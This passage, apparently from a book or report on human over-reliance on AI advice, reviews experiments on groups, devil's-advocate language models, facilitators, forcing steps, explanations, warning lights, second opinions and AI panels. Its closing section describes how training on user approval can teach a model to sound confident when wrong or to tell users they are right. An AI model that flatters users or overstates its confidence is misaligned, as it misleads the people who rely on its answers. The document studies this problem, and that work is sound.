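| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

The AI therefore decides only the 3–2 votes. It is right in 80% of them, compared with 70% for the human majority. These votes make up 44.1% of cases, so the 10-point gain raises the group's overall accuracy from 83.7% to 88.1%.

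This gain depends on the AI's errors being independent of the people's. Cases that divide a group are often hard, and the AI may be less accurate on them too. If it is right in 80% of all cases but in only 70% of those that split the group 3–2, its vote leaves the group's accuracy at 83.7%. The members may also share errors, for example because they all read the same misleading file, and then the group's accuracy is below 83.7%.

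People's errors stop being independent of the AI's if they see its answer before they vote. Suppose each member copies the AI's answer in half of the cases, chosen at random, and uses her own judgement in the rest:

| How often members copy the AI | Each member right | Majority right | Group unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 83.7% | 17% | 99% |
| Half of the time | 75% | 82.6% | 38% | 94% |
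| Always | 80% | 80.0% | 100% | 80% |

When members copy the AI's answer half of the time, each is right more often than before, but the majority is right slightly less often. A member who looks only at her own record will think the AI is helping. The group also agrees unanimously more than twice as often, but its unanimity is weaker evidence than before. If the group then adds the AI's vote to its own, it counts the AI twice. It can reach 88.1% accuracy only if members settle their votes before they see the AI's answer.

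### Groups and individuals judging defendants

The vote assumes that people follow fixed rules. To find out whether an AI silences people in a real discussion, researchers would need to know what each member said and what she privately thought before and after, in groups with and without the AI. Most experiments on groups with an AI have measured other things, such as accuracy.

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals. The AI was the risk-scoring program from the *Loomis* case, COMPAS, which is much older than today's chatbots. Participants recruited online judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Ninety-three worked alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed. Everyone saw the program's prediction first and earned 40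 cents for each right answer.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Decisions that were right | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the COMPAS program more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals could be due to chance. COMPAS was right in only about 57% of the researchers' cases, so groups lost most of what they gained from its right answers by also following its wrong ones. If it had been right in 90% of cases and people had followed it at the same rates, groups would have been about 10 points more accurate than individuals.

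In the chat logs, some groups used the program to settle disagreements, which may be one reason why groups relied on it more. In one group, one member thought a man charged with stealing a car would probably reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The first member then agreed to go with whatever the others thought.

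Tiebreaking of this kind could account for most of the difference. If each group member was as willing to follow the program as a person working alone, groups of three went with their majority, and pairs who disagreed went with the program, then groups would have followed wrong advice about 65% of the time and right advice about 77%. The actual figures were close, at 68% and 76%. If this explanation is right, pairs should have followed wrong advice far more often than groups of three (78% compared with 54%), which researchers could check in the data. The program would also have influenced groups mainly when their members disagreed, which is when it should have influence in the five-person vote, provided it is accurate enough.

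Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly overturned the program's advice (4.09 versus 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups reject the advice when one member disagrees strongly, and accept it when everyone has weak and conflicting opinions. In one group, a member wrote that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted the defendant would reoffend. Another objected that this was only the defendant's second offence and that the first was as a juvenile, and she persuaded the others. Overall, though, groups overturned only 32% of the wrong predictions, while individuals overturned 47%. The groups may have been more confident because they overturned only the most obvious errors.

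Groups whose members had opposing assumptions about which defendants reoffend followed the program less often than other groups (60% compared with 75%), but they were not reliably more accurate. There were only 13 such groups, so this is at most a hint that variety among members protects a group from an AI's influence.

The experiment is relevant to the suppression of minority opinions but did not measure it. The researchers did not ask group members for their own predictions before the discussion, so nobody knows how many members abandoned theirs. The data don't distinguish members who disagreed with the program but said nothing from members who agreed with it from the start.

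### An AI as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view so that the group has to examine it. People often play the part unconvincingly when they don't believe what they're saying, and they risk annoying their colleagues. A language model has no standing in the group to lose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested a language model in this role with 350 people in 120 groups.

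The groups again judged defendants, this time with a program trained on data from which the researchers had deliberately left out Black defendants with few earlier offences. The program was right in 66% of test cases overall but in only 48% of those involving such defendants. Each group member first made a prediction alone. The group then saw the program's prediction and discussed the case, and the majority's final prediction became the group's decision.

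In some groups, a language model played devil's advocate, arguing against either the program's prediction or the view that most members had started with. It either posted three objections at the beginning or joined in throughout the discussion. Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the program throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than those without a devil's advocate, and the gain was small (0.135 standard deviations, p = .047).

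This evidence is weak because the researchers compared each of the four versions with the control groups on three measures, and one result just under the usual threshold of .05 could easily occur by chance in twelve comparisons. None of the versions significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice. The gain in accuracy also came mostly from defendants like those in the program's training data, not from those on whom the program did worst. Members of the more accurate groups rated their performance lowest, and found their teammates' contributions less useful than members of the control groups did. Chiang and colleagues suggest that constant argument was uncomfortable even though it may have helped.

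Having the model argue against the majority made no significant difference. If Asch's result applied to software, a model that sided with the minority should have helped a lone dissenter hold out and perhaps win. The researchers suggest that the model's objections were not persuasive enough, or that they lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes repeated an argument until people ignored it, and a current model might do better.

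In this experiment, the researchers recorded each member's opinion before the discussion and her final vote. They could have used these records to measure suppression, by counting how often an outnumbered member gave up her first answer and checking whether the devil's advocate made this rarer. The paper reports accuracy, reliance on the program and people's opinions of the process, but not how the outnumbered members voted.

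### An AI that speaks for the junior member

In a workplace, people may depend on the colleagues they disagree with. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that recreated this situation with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one randomly chosen "junior", who believed that her pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. The groups made business decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one, so she started out as the only dissenter.

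Each group held one discussion without an AI and one with it. In 12 groups, the AI regularly posted counterarguments to the majority's opinion. In the other 12, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell when an objection came from the junior. The researchers expected the channel to make juniors feel safer.

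| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relayed messages had the opposite effect. Seniors tended to disregard what the AI posted, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior whose argument was posted under the AI's name avoided the risk of disagreeing openly, but she saw the group ignore the argument. She had also given up whatever weight it would have carried coming from a colleague. Some juniors also found it tiring to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI, which posted only after every eight messages.

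Juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised when the AI posted only its own counterarguments, but they did not feel any safer. One junior said of the AI's dissent, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out from the group." Asch's participants felt a similar relief when they had an ally, but the ally also changed what they said. In this study, the final decisions still followed the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

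Lee and colleagues also report that the relayed messages increased juniors' participation. The juniors wrote longer messages but did not send more of them, and the difference in length was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The ratings in the table are also imprecise, because only 12 juniors used each version of the AI.

Of the group experiments with an AI described here, this one comes closest to measuring the suppression of a minority opinion. The researchers knew who was outnumbered and asked her whether she felt safe to disagree and whether the others had heard her, but they did not count the objections she kept to herself. They also tested the AI only as a remedy for pressure from other people. No group had an AI that recommended the seniors' choice, so the experiment didn't test whether such a recommendation would have made the junior give up sooner.

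### An AI that runs the discussion

An AI can also help a group without taking a side, by asking quiet members what they know. Alsobay and colleagues tested this by giving 1,475 participants in 281 groups ten minutes to choose between Eldoron and its rival cities. Some groups had no help, some saw a reminder that people might have different information, and others had a facilitator, who was either a sixth participant or the language model GPT-4o. The facilitators had no facts about the cities and were there to make sure that everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

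| Help for the group | Groups in which every member shared a fact | Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| Reminder | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. The model may have done this by calling on people directly. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs, perhaps because people find it awkward to single someone out.

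The additional facts did not lead to better decisions. The small differences in how often groups chose Eldoron could be due to chance. In 63% of the groups with GPT-4o, members had shared enough that simply adding up the points would have shown Eldoron was best, but only 23% chose it. Facts about Myloria, which everyone had favoured from the start, seem to have influenced the groups more than facts about the other cities. So by the time a quiet member speaks, the others may have already made up their minds.

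These results bear on suppression only indirectly. All five members of each group began with the same preference, so no group had a minority at the start. The groups neglected information that one or two members held, and those members usually did not know it mattered.

Zercher and colleagues gave a hidden profile task to 215 people in 81 teams, some with a ChatGPT-based teammate and some with no AI. When the relevant knowledge was centralised in the AI, teams decided more accurately than those without it. When the AI, like the human members, had only part of the information, teams did no better than all-human ones, partly because they mistrusted the AI. The researchers attribute the greater accuracy in the first case partly to the teams' trust in the AI, but the same trust would mislead a team if the AI's information were wrong. The study compared how teams handled information and how well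 they decided, but did not test whether an outnumbered member deferred to the AI.

A well-informed AI may also come to lead the group. In other experiments, researchers gave human teams an autonomous GPT-4 agent as a teammate and analysed the conversations. The agent often guided the planning and drove the group's decisions while staying socially detached. This could leave less room for other people's proposals, but the conversations wouldn't show objections that people kept to themselves.

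An AI facilitator with no stake in a group's decision can still influence it. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues report two Google DeepMind studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided $7,200 in real donations among charities. Facilitation by a language model did not significantly increase agreement within the groups, but it shifted the share of the money going to certain charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the facilitators influenced the result.

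Participants also preferred discussions with a facilitator, most often because they found them more inclusive. Yet neither their survey answers nor the transcripts showed that members took part more equally, which Parisi and colleagues call an "illusion of inclusion". Staff could therefore tell their company that meetings with an AI feel inclusive while the same people stay silent as before. The study measured how evenly people contributed, so it can't establish whether a quiet member disagreed with the others or had nothing to add.

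## Which designs help people question an AI

The AI devil's advocate did not significantly reduce groups' reliance on wrong advice. Other designs target the individual who reads the advice, and they are based on different assumptions about why people defer. If people defer to save effort, a system can make them think before they accept an answer, or make the answer easier to check. If they overestimate the AI, the system can warn them about doubtful answers or show them an adviser who disagrees. All of these designs can also lead people to reject good advice, so researchers have to measure under-reliance as well as over-reliance.

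### Making people think first

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out" to interrupt a hasty judgement. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they push a person to think at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with AI advice. They recruited 199 people online and showed them pictures of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a similar-tasting replacement with less of it. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another one.

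In one design, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with others that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with a condition that had no AI.

| Participants who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
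|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced the share of wrong suggestions people followed from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on these meals than they would have without the AI. The three steps did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that answering first works better than a short wait.

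The middle row of the table follows from the other two, because the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. It suggests that the forcing steps lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points when the AI was right, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. That loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance. If it is real, and the effects stayed the same, the steps would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points with a better AI that was wrong on only 10% of the meals (0.1 × 19 − 0.9 × 5).

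People can still defer to an AI after committing to their own answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked people in Japan to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, and whether people on a speed date would want to meet again. Everyone answered before seeing any advice. Among the 84 people who then saw one AI's prediction, RSR was 0.49 for income, 0.73 for reoffending and 0.56 for dating, which means they gave up between about a quarter and a half of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. Nobody saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

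The evidence is mixed on whether forcing steps favour people who already like to think. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, people who scored high on it chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement in 11% of cases with a forcing step and 2% without. For people who scored low, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the right ingredient, which was the part of the task where the AI made its mistakes.

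### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

A forcing step makes people put more effort into checking an AI's answer, while an explanation could make checking easier. Many developers hoped that if an AI gave its reasons, people would notice when the reasons were bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer, and that most explanations don't let them do this.

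Their main example is an AI that says whether there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI marks a route, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, a program that judges whether a review is fake might highlight the words that most influenced its verdict, but a reader who sees them still doesn't know whether the review is fake.

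Fok and Weld list 29 tests of AI explanations from earlier research. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tests, and in those three, people with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw only its answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but five successes are few. Fok and Weld also decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and knowing the results could have influenced them.

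An explanation that a person can check should help her accept right answers and reject wrong ones. One that she can't check tends to make her trust the AI more whether it is right or wrong, which reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance. If the AI is more accurate than she is, this extra trust may still raise her accuracy, and a researcher who measures only accuracy could wrongly conclude that she understood the explanation.

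The example of the clerk who reads invoices shows why it matters how long a check takes. Each check saved her 0.48 minutes on average but took a full minute, so it wasn't worth making. If the software marked where on the invoice it had found the amount, and a check then took 15 seconds, every check would be worth making, even though the software would be no more accurate and the clerk no more suspicious of it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to check. The assistant for default judgments also made checking easier by citing the passages behind its recommendations.

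Some answers are hard to check however well the AI explains them. If an AI's answer is that a maze has no way through, it can't mark a route to prove it. Similarly, a radiologist can look at a spot that an AI has marked as cancer, but when the AI marks nothing, she has to search the whole image herself. Explanations are therefore likely to help more against commission errors than against omission errors. An explanation also can't let anyone verify a prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, before the outcome is known.

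The format of an explanation can matter even when its subject stays the same. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* summarises a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in which radiologists made the most accurate diagnoses and relied on a language model more appropriately when it explained its answer step by step. When the model gave a list of possible diagnoses instead, they were more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to such lists. This may be because a radiologist can check each step against the image, while a list gives little help in choosing between the diagnoses.

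### A warning light for doubtful advice

People who can't check every answer could check more selectively if they were warned which ones were most likely to be wrong. This would address what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, which accounted for most of the mistakes made by the fictional doctor with 100 scans. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in the follow-up to their trial of AI-trained physicians and posted the results in June 2026.

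In the new trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in the first trial, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured light for each case. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

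The light depended on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. Qazi and colleagues planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration, so one of the three was the model that had given the advice. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

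The overall result includes the three cases with good advice. If the warnings made no difference on those, they raised scores by about 15 points on the cases with errors. That would be roughly half of the 28-point drop that wrong advice seemed to cause in the first trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. But the warnings may also have led physicians to doubt some good advice, in which case the gain on the cases with errors was larger and under-reliance partly offset it. It isn't possible to tell from the combined score which happened.

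It also can't show whether physicians used their own judgement more. When they saw a red light, they might have rechecked the patient's symptoms and found the mistake. Or they might have trusted the light over ChatGPT and dropped whatever it marked red. Deferring to an accurate light could still help patients, but the physician would no longer be independently checking the software.

Physicians' reliance on a warning light would matter most when the light misses errors. Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 diagnoses, 100 of them wrong, and physicians without a light catch 50 of the errors. A hospital then adds a light that turns red when a diagnosis may be wrong, and the physicians gradually stop examining any case that isn't red. They could then catch up to 80 errors if the light flags 80, but no more than 40 if it flags only 40, which is fewer than they caught without it. The additional misses would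 be omission errors.

Errors were probably easier for the light to detect in the trial than they would be in a hospital. The researchers had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In ordinary use, the mistakes would be ChatGPT's own, and a model that has just given a wrong diagnosis may well rate it as correct. The other two models may make some of the same mistakes, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

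Researchers could test whether the light prompts physicians to think or whether they simply obey it by sometimes showing the wrong colour. Those prompted to think would sometimes overrule a green light on a bad recommendation or a red light on a good one. Those who simply obey the light would do worse in these cases than physicians with no light. The trial tested the light and ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy together, so either warning could have produced the gain. To help separate their effects, researchers could show another group only the benchmark accuracy.

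### Second opinions

Another way to weaken an AI's authority is to show that someone disagrees with it. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which people recruited online judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. For each review, they saw the prediction of an AI that classified 15 of the 20 correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the judgement of another person who had read the review without the AI.

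People who saw second opinions followed the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance (following the AI when it was wrong) fell by about 12 percentage points, and under-reliance (rejecting the AI when it was right) rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the rise in under-reliance slightly outweighed the fall in over-reliance, and accuracy did not improve. If both changes were the same size with other AIs, second opinions would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time (12 ÷ 18). Lu and colleagues likewise suggest that second opinions are more likely to do harm when the AI is better.

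The quality of the second opinions helps explain this result. Lu and colleagues chose three sets of people who agreed with the AI in about 77%, 50% and 30% of cases. From the researchers' figures, these people were right in about 72%, 52% and 42% of cases, so the set that disagreed with the AI most often did worse than a coin toss. Even when someone from the most accurate set disagreed with the AI, the AI was right about 57% of the time. A participant with no view of her own should therefore have become less confident in the AI but followed it anyway. Many participants instead seem to have taken disagreement as a reason to switch.

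In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the same second opinions came from another AI. This made no significant difference. If participants had regarded AI as a special authority, a second AI should have influenced them more than another member of the public. They may have paid more attention to the disagreement than to who disagreed.

The third experiment let 336 people decide whether to request a second opinion, so they could choose to ask only when they doubted the AI. Among everyone who had this option, under-reliance still rose, and over-reliance did not fall significantly. Only a little over a third ever asked, and they were just slightly more likely to do so when the AI was wrong, so their doubts did little to help them find its mistakes.

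Lu and colleagues found less over-reliance among 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and received opinions that usually agreed with the AI. The study compared each person with a similar person who had no access to second opinions. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% in the comparison group, with no significant rise in under-reliance. Under-reliance rose among the 44 people who asked but received opinions that usually disagreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may be more careful than others of the same age and education, so asking may not have caused the improvement. A fairer test would randomly choose which of the people who asked for a second opinion would see one.

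### Panels of AIs that agree or disagree

People can now easily put the same question to several chatbots. Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which was right in 70% of cases. People were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one when predicting income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and whether people on a speed date would want to meet again (a median of 68% compared with 64%), but not when predicting whether defendants would reoffend. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any of these tasks.

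The effect on reliance depended on whether the AIs agreed. For panels of three, the researchers counted the majority's answer as the advice:

| Prediction | RAIR, all three agreed | RAIR, one dissented | RSR, all three agreed | RSR, one dissented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

When all three AIs agreed, people accepted more correct advice but also abandoned more of their own correct answers. Both effects were weaker when one AI dissented. A dissenting AI therefore has much the same drawback as a second opinion from a person, because it makes people more willing to reject the majority whether or not the majority is right. When five AIs predicted whether defendants would reoffend, having one dissent did more harm than good. Among people whose first answer conflicted with the advice,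 the final answer was right 67% of the time if the AIs were unanimous and 37% of the time if one dissented.

Following a unanimous panel can be reasonable. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, they are right in about 93% of the cases where they all agree. But if they are copies of the same model, they will always agree and still be right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's AIs were between these extremes because they were trained on different parts of the same set of cases. A user who consults three chatbots usually can't tell how much to trust their agreement.

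A panel of AIs may also exert some normative pressure. One participant said that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring". But this reaction seems to have been unusual, because average ratings for pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba also gave 88 more people panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. They were no more likely to follow the advice than people who saw the plain version.

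*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) tracked how people's opinions changed during a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. The 127 participants, from Britain and the United States, discussed a factual claim and a question of values. They rated their opinion and confidence before the chat and after each of four rounds. For some, all three agents argued against their opinion throughout. For others, one agent argued against it and two supported it. In a third version, the two supporters switched sides one at a time in the last two rounds.

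On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and quickly became more confident. They changed least when only one agent opposed them. When agents who had supported them changed sides one by one, people's confidence rose later but ended higher than among those who faced a single opponent. Some people apparently took the growing agreement as new evidence, while others became suspicious because the agents didn't explain why they had switched.

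Lee and Lee conclude that a dissenting agent slows opinion change and encourages people to deliberate. But in their study, the dissenting agent disagreed with the participant and the other two agreed with her, so she had less reason to change her mind. To test whether a dissenting agent helps people resist an otherwise united panel, as an ally did in Asch's experiments, researchers would have to give the participant one supporter and two opponents. The study also measured how much people changed their minds, not whether they were right to, so we can't tell over-reliance from under-reliance in the results.

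### How the model expresses doubt

The wording of a model's answers can also warn users. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery Cases* describes a 2025 experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants placed significant trust in a language model's confidently worded answers, and trusted longer answers more. But in the surgical study itself, longer answers tended to be less safe. If people judge a model by its tone, developers could reduce over-reliance by making the tone match how likely the model is to be right.

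Experiments in which an AI expresses doubt have had mixed results. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced excessive agreement with an AI. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, one version of the immediate advice included the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever that confidence was low. People who saw the percentage did not perform significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. A phrase in ordinary language may be harder to ignore than a number, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to tell.

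Hedging can lead people to reject correct answers. In the earlier example, the person is right in 70 of 100 cases and the AI in 90. If the AI hedges every answer and she responds by keeping her own in half of their disagreements, she gets 80 right instead of the 90 she would get by always following it. If it hedges only on the 20 questions that are hardest for it, it gets 12 of those right. If she relies on her own judgement for those 20 and gets 14 right, while following the AI on the other 80, she ends with 92. Hedging helps her only because it shows her which answers to doubt. A standard disclaimer under every reply can't do this, and users may soon stop reading it.

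Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to express no more or less confidence than the evidence supports, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It also accepts that people may trust an AI without checking it, as they trust a good doctor or an encyclopedia, provided that the AI is reliable and their trust depends on that reliability. But users' trust can depend on Claude's reliability only if they have some way to learn how reliable it is on the kind of question they are asking.

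The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's equivalent document, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A model that followed this ranking would not hedge everything to be safe, because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one. Such rules describe what a company wants its model to do, so they are not evidence that the model does it or that users respond as intended.

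### Training on approval

Companies also train models on what users like, which can conflict with encouraging users to doubt the answers. A user usually rates an answer before she finds out whether it was right. If she prefers confident answers, she will rate a confident wrong answer as highly as a confident right one, and a hedged right answer lower. A model trained only on such ratings would learn to sound sure.

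Buçinca and colleagues found a similar conflict. People who trusted a design more, or would have liked to use it more often, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, while those who found the task harder tended to do better at spotting the wrong ingredient. On average, participants rated the forcing steps as more complex than immediate advice but did not like them significantly less. A company that chose the design its users preferred could easily end up with one that made them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

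Pleasing users and helping them question an AI don't always conflict. Users gave above-average approval to Claude conversations with disempowerment potential, but the preference model Anthropic tested did not favour disempowering replies. People don't always reward agreement either. In Lee and Lee's experiment, some participants dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and took the dissenting agent more seriously.

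For questions with known answers, developers can reward accurate confidence directly. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a model gives that its answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on some type of question. If it always states 70% confidence, its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it always states 100% confidence, its average score is 0.30, so training on this score would teach it to express doubt. But developers can't score this way when the model gives advice about whether to leave a job or end a friendship, because there is no agreed right answer. For such questions they have to rely more on people's opinions of the advice, including those of users who like to hear that they are right.
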